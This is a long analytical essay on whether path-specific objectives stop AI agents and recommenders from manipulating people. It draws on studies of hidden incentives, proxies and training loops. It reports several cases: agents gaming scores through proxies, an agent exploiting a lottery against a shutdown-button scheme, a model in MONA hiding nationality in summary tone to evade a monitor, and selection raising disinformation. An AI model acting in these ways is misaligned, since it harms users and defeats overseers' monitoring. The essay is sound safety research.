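Armstrong and Gorman argue that the same problem will arise whenever the two variables have mutual information, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Some opponents raise spending by distorting the ranking, and matches with them also leave a typical pattern in the player's knowledge. A predictor that never sees the ranking learns that this pattern goes with high spending. If the predictor also sees the ranking, and the ranking is set to its original value, the learned link between knowledge and spending may weaken, but there is no general reason for it to vanish.

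The argument is too broad as stated. If the ranking alone causes spending, the designer measures it exactly, and every combination occurs often enough, a good predictor will learn that knowledge adds nothing. The argument holds if the designer measures the ranking imperfectly, as is normal for anything in a person's head.

Suppose nine in ten players who face the mace come to prefer it, and one in ten players who face the longsword also come to prefer the mace. Spending depends only on this preference. The designer surveys players about their ranking, but the survey gets it wrong for one player in five. Among mace players, 18% have changed their minds but appear in the survey as unchanged, and 8% are unchanged and appear so. A mace player with an "unchanged" survey answer has therefore changed with probability 18/26, or 69%, and the predictor should predict that this player will spend about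 15.4. For a longsword player with the same answer, it should predict about 5.4.

Without correction, the mace opponent brings in 12 more than the longsword opponent. Holding the survey answer fixed reduces this advantage only to 10. Extra data doesn't reduce the remaining advantage, because the predictor already makes the best possible use of its inputs.

Rare combinations cause a different problem even with perfect measurement. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who does not notice how powerful the weapons are, and so keeps the same ranking, but buys the mace because it looks good. If such artists are the only players who both learn mace technique and keep their original ranking, the predictor will correctly learn that people in this group pay 20. The agent will then match every newcomer with the mace on the basis of a few artists' purchases. More data would improve the estimate for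 artists but would not show what ordinary players would do if their ranking were restored. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on who happens to be in the rare group, and Armstrong and Gorman expect that either the manipulation will survive or the agent will become unpredictable.

Selecting players who have a certain ranking differs from giving players that ranking, and a capable agent might exploit the difference. In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong had earlier proposed scoring an agent as though some variable, such as whether anyone presses its shutdown button, were independent of its action. The score averages over the pressed and unpressed cases with fixed probabilities. Three years later, a commenter pointed out that the agent could exploit this by entering a lottery and arranging for the button to be pressed if it loses. The agent has then won in every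 case where the button stays unpressed, and the score gives those cases their full fixed probability, however unlikely the win was.

Armstrong and Gorman suggest avoiding shared information altogether by building the hypothetical around a random future event that the agent's current actions cannot affect. That could suit some shutdown schemes, but it helps little with a player's ranking, because the agent's choice of opponent changes the ranking.

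### Proxies in trained models

An experiment in robotics shows how a predictor can bypass the variable its designers want to change. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied robots that act on camera images, and asked how much the risk of failure would drop without a particular disturbance, such as fog or dim light. One predictor they tested received both estimates of which disturbances were present and features of the image. The image features contained the same information as the estimates, so the predictor could ignore the estimates, and switching one of them off did not reliably show the effect of removing the disturbance.

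This predictor detected disturbances with over 90% accuracy. But when it estimated how much removing a single disturbance would change one robot policy's probability of failure, its average error was 0.416. A model that kept information about the disturbances separate from information about the scene reduced this error to 0.095.

The improvement came in favourable conditions, because Sobolewski and colleagues had run the robot with and without each disturbance, including in combinations. Part of the training took the risk the model predicted with a disturbance hypothetically removed and moved it towards the average risk it predicted for images without that disturbance. This can work only where the data include both the combination with the disturbance and the one without it. The separation was also incomplete. A test for leftover information about disturbances in the scene representation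 scored 75, on a scale from 50 (no leakage) to 100 (complete leakage). A designer of the mobile game could try to separate ranking from knowledge in the same way, but would have no real players in the third row to check the result against.

Accuracy is a poor guide to reliance on proxies in language models either. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured how much models relied on a proxy when making predictions about patients. In one setting with twelve fields per patient, the models' accuracy varied by about two percentage points, while their reliance on the proxy varied by 16.7. Choosing among predictors by accuracy would therefore hardly select for how much they rely on the proxy.

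How the designer neutralises a variable also matters. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether language models' explanations reflect what drove their answers, warns that deleting a person's race from a question may achieve nothing if the model can infer it from the name. Replacing the stated race with another is less of a problem, because the model may use the stated value instead of inferring one. A path-specific objective also takes the better option of replacing a value, but the knowledge predictor in the mace example does not use any ranking the designer supplies. As a remedy, *Walk the Talk?* plans to explore changing race and name together.

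*Counterfactual Training* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its method trains models to be less sensitive to features that people cannot change, but even if a designer protects all of those features, changeable ones may preserve enough information to hinder the protection. None of these experiments involved an agent that gained by influencing someone. They make it plausible that a trained predictor would use a proxy in the mobile game, but they do not show how often it would.

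### A means or a side effect

In the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's post, Tom Everitt, who helped devise the original method, agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive on it. The influence can be a side effect of pursuing the real objective, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. He said the control incentive captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that he and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to its name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was "more dangerous than that", since the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

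Everitt is right about the definition. Under the knowledge predictor, the agent's score would stay the same if the ranking alone responded as though the opponent had carried a longsword, so the agent has no control incentive on the ranking. But Armstrong has the stronger argument about how much this matters. Side effects seem tolerable partly because nothing makes them likely to push people in a harmful direction. Suppose the game offers several opponents with maces, and that the more impressively an opponent wins, the more the player overrates the mace, learns about it and spends. An agent scored by the knowledge predictor will choose the opponent that wins most impressively, as a deliberate manipulator would.

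Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem with their condition that the delicate state be stable, meaning that it withstands actions that aren't aimed at changing it. An agent with a good proxy earns the most reward by acting where the state is easiest to change. Players' rankings might therefore hold up well against randomly chosen opponents but shift a great deal under this agent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that no manipulable state is stable under every possible behaviour, so designers have to observe how stable a given state is.

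They illustrate the difficulty with a user who, given their present views, would be most interested in content that would radicalise them. They suggest treating such cases as "incentivized side-effects" and leave the subject for future work. The score is correct in that example, because the user would click on the content even if their views never changed. In the mace example, the score is wrong if the ranking is the real cause of spending, because a player with the original ranking would not have paid 20. Data on the missing combination could correct the mace score, but the agent would still recommend the radicalising content however much data it had.

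Carey's definition of intent would also miss this influence. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if that effect explains why it prefers one policy to another, evaluated in a model of the agent's beliefs. An agent that believes the knowledge predictor would therefore have no intent to change the ranking, even if the ranking caused every mace sale. Carey discusses a learning algorithm whose incentive disappears when the boundary of the agent is redrawn, and observes that harmful influence may still be "finely-tuned" to the objective. That description also fits the choice of the most impressive opponent.

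### Holding more variables fixed

Koen Holtman, who had developed a similar method called counterfactual planning, defended the approach in the same discussion with an example. A site suggests up to five posts, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on a first panda post with probability only 40%, but doing so makes them an enthusiast who clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the designer holds the user's opinion of pandas at its original value, the panda posts score about 0.66, so the agent shows cats.

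The example shows what the method can achieve, but the result depends on a case that is never observed, as with the mace. No user clicks on a panda post and remains indifferent to pandas, so a predictor that used the click history in place of the opinion would still predict that clicks after the first are certain, and the panda posts would keep their score of 2.

Holtman objected that Armstrong and Gorman's redrawn graph of the mobile game leaves out other routes from opponent to purchase. For example, an opponent might win the fight and steal everything the player owns, forcing the player to buy replacements. Another reader had suggested that adding a direct arrow with no variables on it might solve the problem. Holtman answered that one can always replace a chain through a variable with a single arrow without changing the model's predictions, so a bare arrow reflects only the level of detail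 in the drawing.

He is right that the redrawn graph is incomplete, but this does not fix the method. Extra routes give the agent more ways to profit and the predictor more potential proxies. His own version of the graph is more helpful. He restores the direct arrow, adds one between knowledge and ranking, and holds both variables at their original values. He notes that this partly solves the problem of rare combinations. Players who have not yet played a match still have their original knowledge and ranking, so the predictor can learn from real people what such players buy.

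To illustrate the drawback of this remedy with invented figures, suppose the agent can choose a mace expert, a thief or an evenly matched opponent. The mace expert adds 15 to the player's spending, the thief adds 10 in replacements, and the evenly matched opponent adds 4 because the player enjoys the game and buys a new costume. The predictor attributes the mace expert's 15 to knowledge.

| Held at original value | Mace expert | Thief | Even match | Agent's choice |
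|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 10 | 4 | Mace expert |
| Ranking | 15 | 10 | 4 | Mace expert |
| Ranking, knowledge | 0 | 10 | 4 | Thief |
| Ranking, knowledge, possessions | 0 | 0 | 4 | Even match |
| Ranking, knowledge, possessions, enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

If the designer holds only the ranking fixed, nothing changes. If the designer also holds knowledge fixed, the agent stops deceiving players but has them robbed instead, which they may well like less. The agent chooses the opponent the player would want only if the designer also thinks to hold possessions fixed.

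Holtman pointed out that if designers keep splitting variables off the direct arrow and holding them fixed, the agent grows less able to choose actions that maximise purchases. He added that in practice it would be simpler to pick opponents with a random number generator. In the last row of the table, the agent has reached that point. The loss can also begin earlier. If the even match had earned its 4 by teaching the player something useful, holding knowledge fixed would already have removed that reward.

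So Holtman's warning is correct about where the process ends, although the fourth row in this example is better for the player than any row above it. A designer who wants a useful agent has to stop there and leave enjoyment free. If players who come to overrate the mace also tend to enjoy their matches more, a predictor may attribute some of the mace sales to enjoyment, which would again give the agent a reason to choose the mace expert.

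## A simulated recommender: the training loop and the permitted loyalty route

The graphs for the news feed and the mobile game left out variables describing people, but a designer's graph can also leave out part of the training procedure. Companies often train several versions of a system, compare their results and continue with the best. This comparison can reward an agent for influencing people even if the agent's own learning process does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this happens in a simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. Their agents could still gain by changing who used the platform, because the designers had permitted that route.

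### How the simulated users change

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a loyalty that determines how often its members visit. At each step the program draws a visitor, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the visitor clicks on an article according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

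The recommendation then changes the users. Write *g* for the loyalty of the visitor's type and *W* for its interest in the kind of article shown at the top. After each visit,

*g* increases by 0.03 × *W*, and *W* increases by 0.003.

The program then rescales the interests, so when a type becomes more interested in one topic, its interest in the others falls. The rule for *W* imitates the psychological finding that people find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before. The rule for *g* imitates self-selection, in which people return to a service that suits them and leave one that doesn't.

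The chance of drawing a given type is proportional to e^*g*, so small differences in loyalty add up. After 100 recommendations that perfectly match its interests, a type has gained about 3 points of loyalty and visits about 20 times as often as a type whose loyalty has not changed.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as this one does. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes. In the recommender, however, the shift makes prediction easier, because users with one strong interest are more predictable than users with several weak ones, and an audience of one type is more predictable than a mixed one. Accuracy can therefore rise without the recommender getting any better at serving the users it started with.

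### A route through the training procedure

The recommender learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its error on the clicks it has just tried to predict. Its recommendations also affect later clicks, but the adjustment does not depend on those. In a causal graph of one adjustment, a chain of arrows runs from the recommendation to users' later interests but does not continue to the error being reduced, so by the test for control incentives, the recommender has no incentive to change its users.

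Now suppose the company uses population-based training. It trains 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps it replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender that happened to make its users more predictable in earlier steps is now more accurate, so the company copies it. The chain of arrows continues from users' later interests to the accuracy score, and from that score to which recommenders the company keeps. The company still measures accuracy, but the graph of a single adjustment no longer describes what training rewards.

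Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour at more than chance levels, however long it trained, and revealed to one that would. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because its network is too small. In the simulation, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present. Ordinary training hides it, but population-based training can reveal it. A designer who needs an incentive to stay hidden therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including steps that a colleague might add later to save time.

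In 20 runs of the recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change sooner, and the interests ended up further from where they began. The audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Accurate recommenders shift their users more than poor ones however they are trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused larger shifts than the others, while at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. This supports the idea that selection favoured recommenders that changed their users, but the comparison is imperfect because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. The pattern appeared only when the initial audience was roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

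### Two unit tests

To get clearer evidence, Krueger and colleagues devised two tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is therefore 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error each time, but it lowers the total error in the long run if the other number's variance is above 0.25. A learner that minimizes only its current error should keep predicting 0.

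The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the agent's present reward and subtracts 1 from its reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent is giving up present reward to change its future circumstances.

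Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests, but learners with population-based training often failed, especially in large populations with short gaps between comparisons. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to find the higher-scoring behaviour, and frequent comparisons give the program more chances to copy it.

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the learner. Krueger and colleagues tested this by using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as the outer loop and rewarding it for the total reward over the last few steps. The agents cooperated only when the total covered more than one step.

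But population-based training produced cooperation even when the program compared learners after every step. In a small example adapted from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2, but the copy earns 1/2 because the last move in the environment it took over was to cooperate. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the program replaces the defectors one at a time. Each score covers only one reward, but that reward depends on the agent's previous move, which was usually the same as its present one.

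The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that usually cooperates mostly receives the 0 in the top left of the table, and one that usually defects mostly receives the −1/2 in the bottom right. In 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time, in some runs for 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and with ordinary ones the agent always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that an algorithm set to ignore future rewards could still behave as though it took them into account.

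### Why context swapping worked in the tests and not in the recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through a set of parallel environments, one step in each. An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma then leaves the benefit to whichever agent enters that environment next. This raises a rival's score, so the program no longer favours the cooperator.

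In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped all the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the recommender, context swapping made no significant difference to how far or how fast population-based training shifted the users. Krueger and colleagues had not expected it to suit this task, because the 20 audiences start out identical but soon develop different interests, and a recommender that has learned to serve one may do badly with the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that a learner eventually returns to each environment, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it. In their own runs, context swapping slowed both learning and drift at first. Later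 it made the recommenders more accurate, perhaps because their training was more varied, and users' interests ended up drifting further than without it.

Failing one of the tests is good evidence that a training procedure can reward influence over time. Given the contrast between the tests and the recommender, however, a fix that lets the procedure pass has not been shown to work where environments change in more complicated ways.

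### Protecting interests and permitting loyalty

Farquhar and colleagues' graph of the recommender includes interests and loyalty. They mark interests as the delicate state and treat loyalty and the mix of visitors as robust. This is because they assume a platform should not try to change people's interests but may fairly win their loyalty by serving them well.

Their runs used the same ten user types and ten article types, with 20 parallel environments, 2,000 steps and a comparison between recommenders every ten steps. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. The networks still learned from clicks as usual, but the program used the path-specific calculation to decide which networks to copy. It gave each network the score it would have received if its users' interests had taken their baseline values.

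This applied the correction where the incentive arose. If Farquhar and colleagues had drawn only the network's own learning step, they would have found no incentive to influence users' interests, and the selection step would have kept rewarding the drift. They could avoid this mistake because Krueger and colleagues had already found the part that such a graph leaves out.

Farquhar and colleagues tried freezing users' interests, applying a rule for how interests change naturally, and using a default policy of random recommendations. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, with random recommendations reducing it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%. The mix of users shifted about as much as before, as intended.

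Interests still drifted considerably, since users in this simulation become more interested even in articles chosen at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it repeatedly shows each type of user the same topic. The path-specific objective removed only the extra drift that came from selecting networks for their effect on users.

### What an agent can gain by changing who stays

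The loyalty route remained open, and an agent can use it without serving users better. Krueger and colleagues point out that an algorithm can improve its score by driving away the groups it predicts badly.

As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100 visits per round for ten rounds. Half the visits come from predictable users, who click on 90% of well-chosen articles, and half from unpredictable users, who click on 50%. The agent can serve both groups well, or it can show the unpredictable users poor articles in the first round. They click on 20% of those articles and then leave for good. Nobody's interests change in either case.

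| | Total clicks | Clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Serve both groups | 700 | 70% |
| Drive one group away, predictable users fill the gap | 865 | 87% |
| Drive one group away, nobody fills the gap | 460 | 84% |

Holding interests at their baseline changes no figure in the table, because the agent's entire gain comes through loyalty. The theorem does not cover loyalty, which the designer chose to leave in the objective.

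The simulation corresponds to the middle row. The program draws a fixed number of visitors at each step, so when one type leaves, others take its place and the agent loses nothing. On a real platform, total clicks may fall when people leave. An agent scored on total clicks would then have a reason to keep them, but one scored on clicks per visit, or on accuracy, would still do better without them. The designer's choice of measure matters more here than the list of delicate states.

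A site can also appear to change people's minds when it has only changed its audience. If half of its readers hold moderate views and half extreme ones, and it drives away most of the moderates, the typical reader becomes more extreme although no individual's views have changed. Protecting each reader's opinions from influence would not prevent this shift. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off the rest.

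The designer could mark loyalty as delicate as well. The agent would then gain nothing by driving users away, but it would also have no incentive to keep them, which few companies would accept. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) calls user retention an important business objective and describes a recommender at the image-sharing site Pinterest that ranks items partly by how likely users are to save them and come back to them. It might be more promising to permit only the loyalty that comes from good service, but the designer would then need a measurement that distinguished it from other kinds of loyalty.

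### Selection and retraining in current systems

Krueger et al. and Farquhar et al. studied small networks and assumed that users change. Their results show that an outer loop can reward influence over users, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Outer loops are now common and increasingly automatic. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes one that Google runs at YouTube. Language models propose changes to the ranking system, including its reward function, and test them on recorded data. They then choose the most promising versions for experiments on live traffic and rank them by business metrics that take days or weeks to measure. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final figures. The system can run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers worked by hand.

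One of its successful proposals was a reward that accounted for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. It raised the main metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05% and the metric for the page in question by 0.17%. Wang and colleagues present such gains as better alignment with users' long-term satisfaction, which may be right, but the metrics they report would not distinguish that from the new version having made users easier to engage.

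How strongly such an experiment rewards changing users depends on how the company assigns users to versions. If the same people stay with one version for weeks, that version benefits from any habits it has given them. If the company reassigned users at every visit, all the versions would share that benefit, much as in context swapping. But then the company could not measure each version's effect on retention, which depends on what the same person does later. The experiments needed for long-term metrics are therefore also the most likely to reward influence.

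*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, using videos in which celebrities urged late-night viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender's retraining loop. They think the recommender had previously shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and began showing them more of this content when they responded to the reminders.

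On this account the recommender discovered existing tastes rather than creating new ones, so the experiment isn't an example of a system selected for changing people. It shows that a graph running only from the campaign to viewers' bedtimes would have got the sign of the effect wrong, because it would have omitted the larger route, which went from viewers' responses through the recommender's next update and back to the viewers.

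Language models offer more direct evidence that selection by an audience can favour unwanted means. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the message that the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of the messages. This variant increased the share of one model's posts that contained disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. The two exceptions were in the other model's posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% without the prediction training and to 5.5% with it.

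Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and the audience was another language model playing characters. Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated readers. But each audience judged the messages only once, so the models could not have gained by changing how its members would respond in later rounds. Selection in this experiment rewarded influence within a single step, which the recommender's outer loop did not need to do.

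### Limiting the loop

Some recent work limits what happens in such loops without listing delicate states. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that a company repeatedly retrains on the outputs its users choose, while the users' preferences move towards what the model produces. If the company uses no other data, an output with a large enough initial lead displaces all the others.

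As a simplified example, suppose one kind of picture makes up 60% of a model's output, and users prefer it in 60% of the cases where they see one of each kind. Its share rises to about 65% after one round of retraining on their choices and about 69% after a second. The share rises faster if users' preference for it also grows. But if half of the training data always comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of both kinds, and users' preference stays at 60%, the share settles at about 55%.

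Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point, even when preferences change. Their bound is cautious, though. With a moderately strong preference (a sharpness of 1 in their model), it guarantees stability only if users' choices supply less than 1% of the training data. A larger share would probably be safe in practice, as in the example. Adding outside data limits drift that nobody has an incentive to cause, a problem that Farquhar and colleagues left unsolved. But someone must decide what that data should contain, which comes close to deciding what people ought to like.

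*MONA* targets the incentive instead, by training an agent one step at a time on an overseer's approval. In one experiment, a language model first summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with *MONA* did not learn to signal nationality, although it received the same rewards at each step.

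For a recommender, this kind of training would remove the reward for changing users' interests or driving some users away, because that reward comes only later. It would not stop an agent from exploiting a user within one step, for example by telling them what they want to hear. *MONA* does not recommend the method for present systems, since it may reduce performance and developers can still catch most reward hacking by other means.

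The protection depends on what the overseer bases approval on. In a further loan experiment, the overseer approved each summary according to the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The summarising model soon learned to signal nationality to that model through the tone of its summaries. Each training step still optimised only its own reward, but that reward now included the result of a later step. An overseer who approved recommendations by checking which users had come back a week later would reopen the loyalty route in the same way. So would a company that trained several short-sighted recommenders and kept the one with the best retention.

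## A medical adviser: when the agent's model is not the designer's

The simulated recommenders were small networks that predicted clicks. A more capable agent may plan with a learned model of causes and effects. If a designer tells such an agent to disregard its influence on some human state, the designer relies on the agent's model to contain that state and connect it correctly to the reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer can infer about an agent's model from its behaviour.

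In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. During training it learns exactly how often each treatment works and how the results correlate with blood pressure. It then advises patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

Bellot and colleagues describe two models that the AI might have learned, called A and B here. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The table shows whether each type recovers under treatment 0 and under treatment 1.

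| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | In training (A and B): 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model A: 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model B: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

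Both models make the same predictions for every patient in training, so an AI with either model prescribes treatment 1 and predicts the results perfectly. Their predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5 when blood pressure is 1, which never happened for these types in training. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A keeps prescribing treatment 1, while an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. An observer cannot tell from the training records which will happen.

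### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call an AI "grounded" in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its model gives all the variables the same probabilities as the environment does. A grounded AI makes no prediction errors that more data from the same environment could correct. Models A and B are both grounded.

Their first theorem gives the condition under which an observer who knows only that the AI is grounded can rule out a decision in a changed environment. There must be an alternative that does better under every model consistent with the training data. If the AI knows nothing about the individual patient when it chooses, and the change fixes blood pressure at 1, then decision *d* rules out decision *d*\* exactly when

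P(pressure 1 and cured, under *d*) > P(pressure 1 and cured, under *d*\*) + P(pressure 0, under *d*\*).

Patients whose blood pressure was 1 anyway will respond as they did in training. The others might respond in any way, so the inequality allows for the worst case, in which *d* cures none of them and *d*\* cures them all. In the example, treatment 1 could have a success rate from 0.4 to 1 among patients on the second drug, and treatment 0 from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

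This condition is hard to meet. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, it can hold only when more than half of the training patients already have a pressure of 1. In the example, where treatment 1 cures all such patients and treatment 0 cures half of them, their share would have to exceed two thirds, but it is 40%.

The problem is worse when the observer knows less. The next table gives lower bounds on how much better the AI could consider one treatment than the other. The observer can rule something out only if the lower bound is above zero.

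| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions in training, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Predictions off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Perfect predictions, but the new patients differ in unknown ways, and 90% have pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |

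If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure has changed, the bounds fall to −1 for any pair of decisions, whatever the training data.

Training in several environments narrows the range, and so does knowing part of the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once some third variable is known. But when the concern is influence on people, the designer may have got that structure wrong.

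### What the AI's model implies about harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues also claim in their introduction that what an AI's model implies about the fairness and harm of its own decisions "can provably not be inferred from observing its behaviour alone". Their theorem on fairness supports this. Under their definition, a decision is fair to a person if, according to the AI's model, the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose 60% of the women given some treatment recover. The AI's model might imply that all of these women would have recovered had they been men, or that none would have. The difference between their recovery rate as men and their actual rate could therefore be anything from −0.6 to +0.4. This range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that an AI regards its decisions as unfair. Nor can it show that the AI regards them as nearly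 fair, because the range always has a width of 1.

For harm, the claim is too strong. A treatment harms a patient, under the definition they use, if the patient would have done better with the default treatment. In the medical example, take treatment 0 as the default. Success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 fit a model in which treatment 1 harms nobody, because it cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured. They also fit a model in which it harms 40% of patients, because the two treatments cure entirely different people. But if the default cured 90% of patients and the chosen treatment only 30%, any grounded model would imply harm to at least 60%. (The formula printed in the paper gives the right range for the medical example but not in general, because it bounds the share of patients whom both treatments would cure.)

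### From blood pressure to states of mind

The same reasoning applies if we replace the treatments with posts, recovery with a click, and blood pressure with whether the reader is calm. Suppose the designer tells an agent to choose posts as though the reader would stay calm whatever it showed them. Holding the reader's mood fixed is an intervention, like the second drug, and ordinary training doesn't determine what the agent's model will predict under it. Agents with models A and B would choose different posts, even though both predicted every click rate perfectly.

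The difference between the agent's model and the designer's matters most when the agent does its own planning. If the designer's program computes the score during training, the agent's model does not affect the score, though it still affects what the agent does in situations that training did not cover. If the agent computes the score itself, the score depends on a part of its model about which training provided no evidence.

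The agent's model may also lack a variable for mood. As Holtman pointed out about the mobile game, a direct arrow can replace a chain through a variable without changing the predictions. One agent might have learned that alarming posts get clicks because they frighten people, and another only that they get clicks. Both would show the same posts in training, so watching them would not reveal which human variables their models contain.

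### Variables of different grain

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI's model and the observer's records use the same variables. But a trained agent may categorise people differently from its designer. Suppose, for example, that readers can be in four states of mind about some issue. The agent's model distinguishes all four, but the designer records only whether a reader is for or against it.

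| State of mind | Click rate | Designer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly against | 0.1 | Against |
| Mildly against | 0.2 | Against |
| Mildly for | 0.3 | For |
| Fervently for | 0.8 | For |

A post that moves a reader from mildly against to mildly for raises the reader's click rate by 0.1. It also changes the recorded opinion, so a path-specific objective that holds recorded opinion at its baseline removes the gain. A post that moves a reader from mildly to fervently for raises the click rate by 0.5 but leaves the record unchanged, so the agent receives full credit for the extra clicks, as with anxiety in the news feed. The objective therefore removes the smaller incentive and leaves the larger one, even though the designer may well worry more about mild supporters becoming fervent.

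The instruction "set opinion to for" is also ambiguous. It could mean making the reader mildly for, with a click rate of 0.3, or fervently for, with a click rate of 0.8. The designer might use the average among current supporters, but that depends on how many of them are fervent. The average is 0.35 if nine in ten are mild, and 0.75 after a campaign that leaves nine in ten fervent. The effect of changing someone's opinion from against to for could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.7, depending on where the reader starts and ends. An experiment would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would measure only the mix of mild and fervent support that its own method of persuasion produced.

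Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a fine one. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as treating each level of detail as a separate causal model and relating them with a mapping. The usual requirement is that, for every intervention we care about, two procedures give the same answer. In the first, we intervene in the fine model, let the effects unfold, and translate the result into coarse terms. In the second, we translate the intervention first and let its effects unfold in the coarse model.

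The mapping from four states to two fails this requirement. Making a reader mildly in favour and making them fervently in favour both translate into "set opinion to for". The coarse model can give only one click rate for this, but the actual rates differ by 0.5. The mapping would work if both kinds of supporter clicked equally often, and both kinds of opponent did too. It would also work if every available way of changing opinions produced the same mixture of states. But an agent that chooses posts by their clicks will favour those that produce the most fervour.

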